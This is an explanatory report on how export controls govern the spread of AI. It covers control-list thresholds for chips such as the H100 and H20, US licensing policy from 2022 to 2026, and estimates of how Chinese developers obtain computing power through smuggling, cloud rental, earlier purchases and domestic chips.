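# Why export controls on chips and software only partly govern the spread of AI, and what outreach, standards and self-governance can add

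## What are export controls, and which parts of AI can they reach?

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone may send certain goods, software or know-how to another country or to a foreign person. Much of what these laws cover, such as chemicals, machine tools and computer chips, is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or weapons uses. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, because exporters can apply and officials weigh each case, but officials can announce beforehand that they expect to refuse. When *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compared national systems, the United States generally did this for controlled chips bound for China, which the paper describes as a licence rule in law and a ban in fact.

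Since October 2022 the United States has relied heavily on export controls to slow China's AI industry. But AI is hard to license because only some of it is hardware that has to be shipped. The rest is files and skills, which are hard to stop at a border, so researchers have also proposed measures that act earlier, on the people who create the technology. These include outreach to researchers, standards for responsible innovation (identifying and reducing a technology's risks while it is still under development) and rules that researchers and companies set for themselves.

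### What triggers a licence

Export controls most often apply because of the item being exported. A control list describes goods, software and technology by their technical parameters, and anything that meets a description needs a licence for export to the destinations the rules specify. The US list is the Commerce Control List. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use controls, added four entries to it for high-performance chips and related equipment and software.

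Controls can also depend on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of people, companies and institutions whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, and suppliers need a licence to deal with them. The list includes Huawei, the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura.

End-use controls require a licence because of what an item will be used for, and some apply to almost anything that might go into making weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call such a rule a catch-all when it covers items that are on no control list. It applies if the exporter knows of the forbidden use, or if the government has told the exporter about it, sometimes in a letter to a single company (an "is-informed" letter). Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, in *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and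 Emerging Technology (CSET), pointed out how far these older rules already extend into AI. American law also restricts what Americans do, as well as what they ship, so an American who helped someone build a bioweapon with an AI model would break export control law whatever country the model came from. The main weakness of catch-all rules is that an exporter who has no reason to suspect a customer won't know to apply for a licence.

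One shipment can meet all three tests. A server full of AI chips may need a licence because the chips are on the list, because the buyer is on the Entity List, or because the seller knows that the buyer designs missiles. When BIS reviews an application for a listed item, it also considers the buyer, the destination and the purpose.

### Who writes the rules

Most American allies base their controls on four international regimes, which are groups of states that agree on what to control and then write the result into national law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use items, matters most for AI. Every member, including Russia, must consent to an addition, and members can usually add items only once a year. Allen and Goldston estimate that a new entry can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. The founding document also forbids directing the arrangement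 against any state or group of states, so members could not use it for controls aimed at China even if they agreed on the technology.

Even after Wassenaar members agree to control a technology, they may struggle to put the control into their own rules. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the members to list intrusion software, which people use to break into computers, and systems for monitoring internet traffic. When the United States tried to add the entry to its own rules, industry objected so strongly that the government withdrew its text and went back to renegotiate. The 2017 version is narrower and has many more exemptions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*, a report from the University of Maryland and the Strategic Trade Research Institute, Viski, Jones and colleagues (2020) cite the episode as a sign of how hard it is to list a technology before its military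 use is clear.

In the European Union, the Dual-Use Regulation governs export controls. The EU cannot require its members to control semiconductor technology that the regimes have not listed, but Article 9 lets a member state control an unlisted item on its own for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands did this for chip-making equipment in June 2023. The United States has the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS can change quickly and without asking other countries. *Export Controls*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), contrasts that freedom with the EU's need for consensus among 27 governments that regard export control as their own national security business. The American rules also apply to some goods made entirely abroad, if American technology or software, or equipment derived from it, was used to make them. No ally has a real equivalent.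 The EU and the United States now cooperate more closely, especially over Russia, but *A Tale of Two Systems* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2024) still finds considerable differences between their systems in substance and focus.

Delays in enforcing export controls give buyers time to import the goods first. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chip-making equipment in March 2023 and began enforcing them that July and September, respectively. In June and July, Chinese firms imported $5 billion worth of such equipment, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Allen and Goldston, who take the figures from the *Financial Times*, do not attribute the delay to missing legal powers alone. Both governments eventually acted under existing laws, which suggests that political will or American diplomacy was at least part of the problem.

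### The parts of AI that can cross a border

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through chips. It starts with three technical inputs (data, algorithms and computing power) that skilled people combine into a trained model. Only computing power is a physical object, and the paper draws four advantages from this. First, outsiders can detect it, since large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Second, a supplier can withhold a chip from a particular buyer, which is much harder to do with a file. Third, officials can count chips and measure what they do. Fourth, a few firms dominate the hardest steps of production. For instance, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that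 the most advanced chips require.

That argument is about which input is easiest to govern. It does not follow that whoever governs chips governs AI, and Sastry and colleagues do not claim that it does. They acknowledge that their analysis emphasises chips partly because it focuses on deep learning, which needs unusually large numbers of them. They also list what could undermine the approach: better algorithms that need less hardware, small specialised models with dangerous abilities, and buyers with strong incentives to evade the rules. Wired-Gov's April 2026 commentary, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, goes further, arguing that the technology has already outgrown a policy centred on hardware.

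Data, algorithms and trained models can all be copied at almost no cost. Kolja Brockmann, who studies dual-use controls at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines all three in a 2026 paper. Developers usually publish basic learning algorithms, which are used in every sort of AI system. Raw training data shows little about what a model is for, but the purpose becomes clearer the more someone selects and labels the data for a particular task. Many arms makers commission their own data sets, which makes the military purpose easier for a licensing officer to recognise.

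Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has the model's architecture has the working model without paying to train it. In January 2025, the United States added the weights of certain advanced models to its export control list through the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally deleted the entry in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports. Weights, data and algorithms can still need a licence as "software" or "technology" connected with another controlled item, but the legal tests for this are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Material in the public domain is generally exempt.

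With remote access, a customer in one country uses chips and models in another over a network, so neither the chips nor the model files move. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity this way fell outside its regulations. It also took the view that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, provided that they could not download the software and received no code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

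The rule in that title took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the shipper knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of chip power. BIS controls the end use of the chips and has not declared rented computing to be an export, so its control over the service still depends on the delivery of physical chips.

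Know-how is the least tangible part of AI, but export controls can reach it. The Wassenaar definition of technology includes technical assistance as well as documents. Under American law, an engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California has made a "deemed export", even though nothing has left the building. Authorities seldom see such transfers. Brockmann writes that proving a violation may require specialised audits and digital forensics, and some researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

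### What proliferation means, and why governments mind it

In arms control, proliferation is the spread of weapons and of the means to make them. In AI, the word covers both the spread of the ability to develop advanced models and the spread of their use, and one can happen without the other. An organisation needs chips in bulk, data and experienced people to develop an advanced model, but it can use one with only the weights and enough hardware to run them, or through an account with a company that runs the model for it. When a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, use can spread around the world in a day while the ability to build the next model barely spreads.

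Chip controls mainly affect AI development and the number of users a developer can serve. They do much less to stop a small group from running a single downloaded model. The spread of AI can be dangerous in both cases. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020) trace one class of risk to how widely the technology, "or knowledge to design it", is available to those who would use it for military or destabilising purposes.

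Governments usually have several aims at once, and these determine which kinds of spread they worry about. The oldest aim is to limit the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Another is military advantage over a rival. European law adds human rights, though governments had not yet tested its catch-all control on cyber-surveillance tools when Allen and Goldston wrote. The last aim is a commercial lead, which officials rarely separate from a military one. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." When announcing its remote-access rule, BIS (2026) said it was committed both to the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from being exploited in ways that threaten national security.

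The mix of aims matters because each aim needs different partners. Nearly every supplier state can agree to keep equipment from a nerve-gas programme, but a Dutch or Japanese company has no comparable interest in preserving an American lead. Viski and colleagues thought in 2020 that American policy on emerging technology might already be moving from weapons towards competitive edge. They expected list-based controls with that motive to fail in most situations and perhaps to make malicious use harder to limit. Existing treaties also give far more guidance on the older aim. A licensing officer knows to refuse a model meant for a biological weapon, but states have never codified which other military uses of AI deserve the same strictness. Brockmann finds no common standard that creates an export control obligation for a model that selects targets.

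### How the question arose

The present debate goes back to the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which required the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies. That November, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on fourteen fields, including biotechnology, AI and hypersonics, but nobody could say which part of AI an official would put on a control list.

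In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper for CSET, Carrick Flynn argued that new controls on general-purpose software, untrained algorithms and ordinary data sets would probably fail and would hurt American firms. Software and data with a specific military use were worthwhile targets, but existing law already covered them. Flynn thought the best target was the equipment for making AI chips, because a few firms in allied democracies produced it. Flynn advised against controlling the chips first, since this would push the target country to build its own chip industry while it could still buy the machines. Washington restricted chips and American equipment together in October 2022, but controls on many Dutch and Japanese machines came nine to eleven months later, in the order Flynn had warned against.

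The Maryland report appeared in June 2020, after meetings with experts in 2019 and 2020. It examined six routes for controlling AI transfers, including software, data, hardware and services, and then considered measures that don't depend on control lists. Its policy options include better enforcement of catch-all controls, outreach, criteria for research, norms and self-policing by companies.

In a SIPRI study of November 2020, Boulanin and colleagues write that responsible innovation "could perhaps be described as an upstream aspect of arms control", because it starts during research and development, before there is a finished item to transfer. In the usual sequence, they explain, states recognise a problem with a weapon, agree on limits, and then apply those limits to laboratories and firms through tools such as export control. This sequence suits AI badly, because AI has many uses, only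 some of them dangerous, and changes faster than diplomats negotiate. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and by the time of the study states still disagreed on what such a weapon was. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that responsible innovation has no enforcement mechanism. One of their remedies is to connect it to internal compliance programmes, the staff, training and procedures that universities and companies already use to comply with export control law.

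Brockmann examined the legal side in a 2022 book chapter, "Applying Export Controls to AI", and by 2026 was describing export controls as one of several instruments, alongside responsible innovation, responsible procurement, research security and sanctions. *Reforming Export Control Regimes* proposes that the existing regimes themselves adopt practices from responsible innovation, such as anticipating risks and giving outsiders a structured role in the work.

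## How does a control list decide which AI chips need a licence?

To find out whether an AI chip needs a licence, an exporter calculates a score from a few numbers on the chip's datasheet and compares it with a threshold published in the control list. The American entry for AI chips is 3A090 on the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten this entry several times since October 2022, largely because chip designers can do the same calculation and design chips that score just below the threshold.

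### The formula and the thresholds

The score is total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives this formula for one processing unit, and the exporter adds up the results for all the units on the chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

One MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and nearly all of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised figure in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. In the regulation's example, 300 teraflops at 16 bits gives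 a TPP of 4,800, as do 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

A chip can often do twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score at either length. If the scores differ, the highest counts. The exporter must use the top speed the manufacturer claims, excluding any gain from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros. Nvidia's headline figures often include this gain, which doubles them.

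The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only the area of logic chips with three-dimensional transistors counts. BIS added this measure in October 2023 to stop suppliers from selling several small chips, each below the TPP threshold, that a buyer could combine into one powerful processor. A small chip that does a lot of computing for its size now needs a licence at a much lower TPP.

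| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

These are the thresholds in the January 2025 text, and both chip rules that BIS issued in 2026 build on its definition of TPP. Paragraph b covers the less sensitive chips, and an exporter may be able to ship those meant for data centres under a licence exception after notifying BIS. Both paragraphs exclude any chip with a TPP under 4,800 that its maker did not design or market for data centres, so they do not cover most gaming hardware.

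### Working it out for the H100 and the H20

Nvidia's datasheet lists the version of the H100 for large servers at 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits with sparsity, or about 989 without it. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold in a.1. The chip measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4, which would also be enough on its own to require a licence.

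The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does 148 teraflops at 16 bits. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and two more teraflops would have brought it to the 2,400 in b.1 and put it on the list. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100 and disabled many of the processing units. The disabled units still count towards the area, so the density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the 3.2 in b.2. The H20 therefore met none of the four descriptions.

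It would take nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, but TPP measures only arithmetic. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. When a trained model generates text, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the H20 is much closer to the H100 at running models than it is in TPP.

### From the A800 to the H20

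The Bureau of Industry and Security created the entry in October 2022 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). At that time, a chip needed a licence only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-exchange condition made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's leading chip of the previous generation, the A100, narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

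Nvidia then sold China the A800, which was an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800. Neither needed a licence, although their processing power was unchanged.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original paragraphs with simpler ones, which dropped the link-speed condition and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which kept the H100's full link speed because link speed no longer affected whether a chip needed a licence.

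| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 entry | October 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia designed chips to fit under both versions of the list, but it had to remove much more performance the second time. The A800 matched the A100 except for a one-third cut in link speed, while the H20 had 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100. Designing a chip to score just under a threshold complies with the rule, so the threshold should be judged by how much useful performance the company has to remove. By that standard, the 2023 entry was far better than the 2022 one, though it left a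 large gap on memory. BIS partly closed that gap in December 2024 by adding high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in AI chips, as paragraph c of the same entry. The paragraph covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. It excludes memory already packaged with a processor, so it affects Chinese firms trying to build their own AI chips but not sales of the H20.

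The same thing happened with gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of nearly 5,300, so it needed a licence for China after the 2023 change, even though Nvidia sold it mainly to gamers. Within months Nvidia released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### A licence requirement is not a refusal

The list determines only whether an exporter has to apply for a licence. The policy for granting licences can change suddenly, even if the chip and the list stay the same.

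In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. The government imposed this requirement by notifying the company directly, without changing the thresholds in 3A090. By using bandwidth, it in effect returned to the kind of criterion that BIS dropped in 2023. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August President Trump confirmed an arrangement for Nvidia to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

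The licensing policy for the H200 then changed in a similar way, though the chip stayed on the list throughout. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and faster memory. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the regulations. Officials previously applied a presumption of denial, but they now judge each application for China on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

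The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000, which suggests that officials chose which chips to allow and then set the limits to fit them. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remains under the presumption of denial. In nine months the United States went from holding back a chip with a TPP of 2,368 to considering sales of one with nearly seven times that figure.

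The January rule also has conditions that a simple threshold lacks:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company cannot design a new one to fit under 21,000.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
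- The buyer must screen its own customers, to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm its performance.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Few arrived at first. In July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

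By then China itself was restricting H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies wanted the chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Earlier in November, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stock as sales or the count is too high. In either case, the number of approved licences is a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers have.

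### Why technical lists age

A control list most visibly loses its effect when chipmakers design chips to fall just below its threshold, which they can do because the threshold is published. Ordinary progress has a similar effect. BIS set a threshold of 4,800 in 2022 to cover the best data-centre chips of 2020, and a gaming card passed it within days of the rule. As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary products unless officials raise it, and each increase frees chips that officials once thought too dangerous to sell.

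A threshold for one chip also doesn't limit how many a customer buys. A company with 7,000 H20s has more total processing power than one with 1,000 H100s, though this somewhat overstates the H20s' advantage, because the company will pay more for electricity and have to divide the work among more machines. No paragraph of 3A090 depends on the size of the order. BIS has since tried thresholds based on totals, most recently one equal to about 760 H100s in its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

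International lists change more slowly still. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list measures computers by a formula that its members agreed in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American rules four months later. The formula, adjusted peak performance, counts calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives extra weight to vector processors, a type common in scientific supercomputers. This made sense for machines that simulate weather or nuclear explosions, but AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The H20 manages only about one teraflop at 64 bits, so a computer full of H20s scores low under the Wassenaar formula.

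Four months was quick compared with the time the United States took to adopt a set of changes that Wassenaar members had agreed in 2018. It adopted them in September 2020, and that December the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) had to correct its mistakes in six of the entries.

The EU's list combines the lists of the four international regimes, so its entry for computers uses the Wassenaar formula. The EU and Wassenaar lists also cover chipmaking equipment and several kinds of specialised chip, such as those that can withstand radiation. The United States added 3A090 independently of Wassenaar. The EU normally waits for the regimes to act, but in September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers, more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits that a few Wassenaar members had kept off the common list. American officials have encouraged such parallel action.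 A September 2024 rule gives easier treatment to countries with equivalent controls on the same items (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

### Counting chips by country

The most ambitious attempt to control the quantity of chips exported was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into three tiers.

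The top tier held the United States and 18 close allies, which could keep buying chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier held China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and officials would normally refuse them licences. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one customer, did not count towards the limit. Companies that met strict security conditions could get permission to build much larger data centres.

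Unlike 3A090, the rule stopped buyers from getting around it by ordering a larger number of weaker chips. But it did so by ranking friendly countries, with Poland and Portugal in the middle tier and ten other EU members, including Germany and Spain, at the top. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it complained of damage to relations with dozens of countries given "second-tier status", a phrase quoted by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks.

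BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether this was a proper way to end a regulation. GAO decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the order not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress. BIS had never sent the order to Congress, according to Pillsbury.

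BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the replacement restores the earlier licence requirements for China and other countries that the United States already treated as risks, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason for adding these five is diversion, the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The replacement therefore brings back a smaller middle tier, without national limits.

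### What a list does well

A list is still more predictable than any rule about purpose, because two people with the same datasheet should reach the same answer. The exporter doesn't have to guess what a customer in Shenzhen intends to do with a server, and a customs officer or a laboratory can check the answer by examining the chip. A company planning a product knows years ahead which designs it can sell freely. Honest exporters want this predictability, which also let Nvidia design the H20.

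The American rules are complicated. One commenter on the 2022 version wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that others would break it by accident or refuse lawful orders to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway. When asked for more time before new rules took effect, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. That is a fair point, given what they imported while Japan and the Netherlands prepared their controls.

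Checking is hardest when the chip is new and its designer has a reason to lie about it. Most chip designers own no factory and pay a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make their products. Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless there is good evidence against it, and the customer's word is not enough. A designer that BIS has approved can vouch for the score. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion), a number it can estimate from the chip's area and the manufacturing process. The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers that BIS has not approved.

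Lists work best of all on the machines that make chips. The American entry for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, covers every machine that uses a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, including ASML's extreme ultraviolet models. For older machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, the exporter calculates the smallest feature that the machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

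The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. An immersion machine, which puts water between the lens and the silicon, reaches about 1.35, and 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 is roughly 36 nanometres, under the limit of 45. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives 52 nanometres, so the entry doesn't cover it. The entry also sets a limit on overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up one layer of the pattern with the layer below. An immersion machine with an error of 1.50 nanometres or less falls under the main entry, and a separate entry covers errors up to 2.40. BIS also lists equipment that would improve a machine's overlay after delivery, so a buyer can't import a weaker model and upgrade it freely.

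Nvidia could produce a new version of a chip for China within months by disabling parts of it. A toolmaker has much less room to weaken its product, because a lithography machine with poor overlay is of little use for advanced chips, and the customer cannot compensate by buying more machines. There are also few other sellers. These are practical reasons to follow Carrick Flynn's 2020 advice to control the equipment before the chips. That approach depends on the supplier countries acting together, though. In 2022 a member of Congress passed on a warning to BIS that if American companies cannot sell, foreign ones, including Chinese ones, will try to fill the gap, and this applies to machines as well as chips.

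## How do restricted developers obtain computing power despite the lists?

Chinese developers have four main ways to get computing power that the United States wants to deny them. They obtain chips smuggled through third countries, rent chips in foreign data centres, use chips they bought before a rule took effect, and buy chips designed in China. Renting was generally lawful until BIS restricted it in November 2026, and American law can do little to prevent the last two.

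Researchers usually measure all four in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed at 8 bits by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H20 counts as 0.15. Like TPP, the measure leaves out memory.

### Diversion through third countries

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that smuggled computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

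Epoch estimated how much computing power has been smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. The first estimate starts with court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gave 700,000.

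The two results are close but not independent, because both draw on some of the same chips and press reports. The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch assumed between 10% and 80%, most likely about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the documented total. In one, the Justice Department has charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, but alleges that most of the rest went there too. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and is based on press reporting. Epoch mentions a plea deal in only one of its cases, which involved 1,776 H100s.

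Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Its final estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips of various kinds, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch borrowed much of its dealer model from this work, so the agreement between them is weak confirmation.

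Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' figures for the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, an importer may record where goods were made, while an exporter records where they went next.

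### Renting chips abroad

Estimates of how much computing power China rents are even less certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip suppliers sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out computing, and the capacity that American frontier labs use, among other deductions, which left about 9 million for anyone to rent. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the real number is probably near the lower end, and cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about 1 million. As far as King knows, cloud companies don't share the real number even with the American government.

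Some individual deals are public. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists several:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.
- Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a chip that Nvidia may not sell to Chinese customers.
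- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Developers also rent chips in Europe. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary, which rented them from the British company Nscale, according to a company filing reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026).

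### Earlier purchases and Chinese chips

Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the new licence requirement of April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, which implies nearly 1.5 million H20s. Some of this was stockpiling, but many buyers simply needed chips, and the H20 was the best they could legally get. The figure excludes the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold to China before October 2023. Export controls cannot recall any of these chips, although the chips lose value as newer ones appear.

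Most available forecasts for chips designed in China concern Huawei. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS average of several forecasts that Huawei would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, measured by TPP. The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP, so the forecast also equals 390,000 H100s. Huawei's best available chip when the post appeared, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of an H100's performance. The 910C may not be wholly Chinese, since the post repeats a common belief that its processors came illicitly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

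| Route | H100-equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total to the end of 2025, Epoch AI |
| Renting | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end | Capacity in early 2026, King |
| Earlier purchases | about 220,000 | H20s only, 2024 to April 2025, Epoch AI |
| Chinese chips | about 390,000 | Huawei's forecast output for 2026 |

These figures cannot be added up, because they cover different periods and one is a forecast. The percentage that rentals add to China's computing power also depends on whether smuggled chips are counted in the baseline. King calculates that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by about 60%, which implies that China has about 1.1 million of its own. That is close to Epoch's figure for legal imports and domestic production alone. If the baseline also includes the 660,000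 smuggled H100-equivalents, the same rentals add less than 40%.

Researchers also disagree on the total amount of computing power in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used demand for computing there to estimate about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who independently counted supply got almost the same number, though the author accepts that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Epoch's figures imply about 2 million at the end of 2025. The gap may come partly from different dates, but it is larger than the amount most individual routes supply.

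### Why renting fell outside the law

A company that remotely rents a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of its calculations, not the chip or any controlled software or technology. For this reason, BIS had treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export since 2009.

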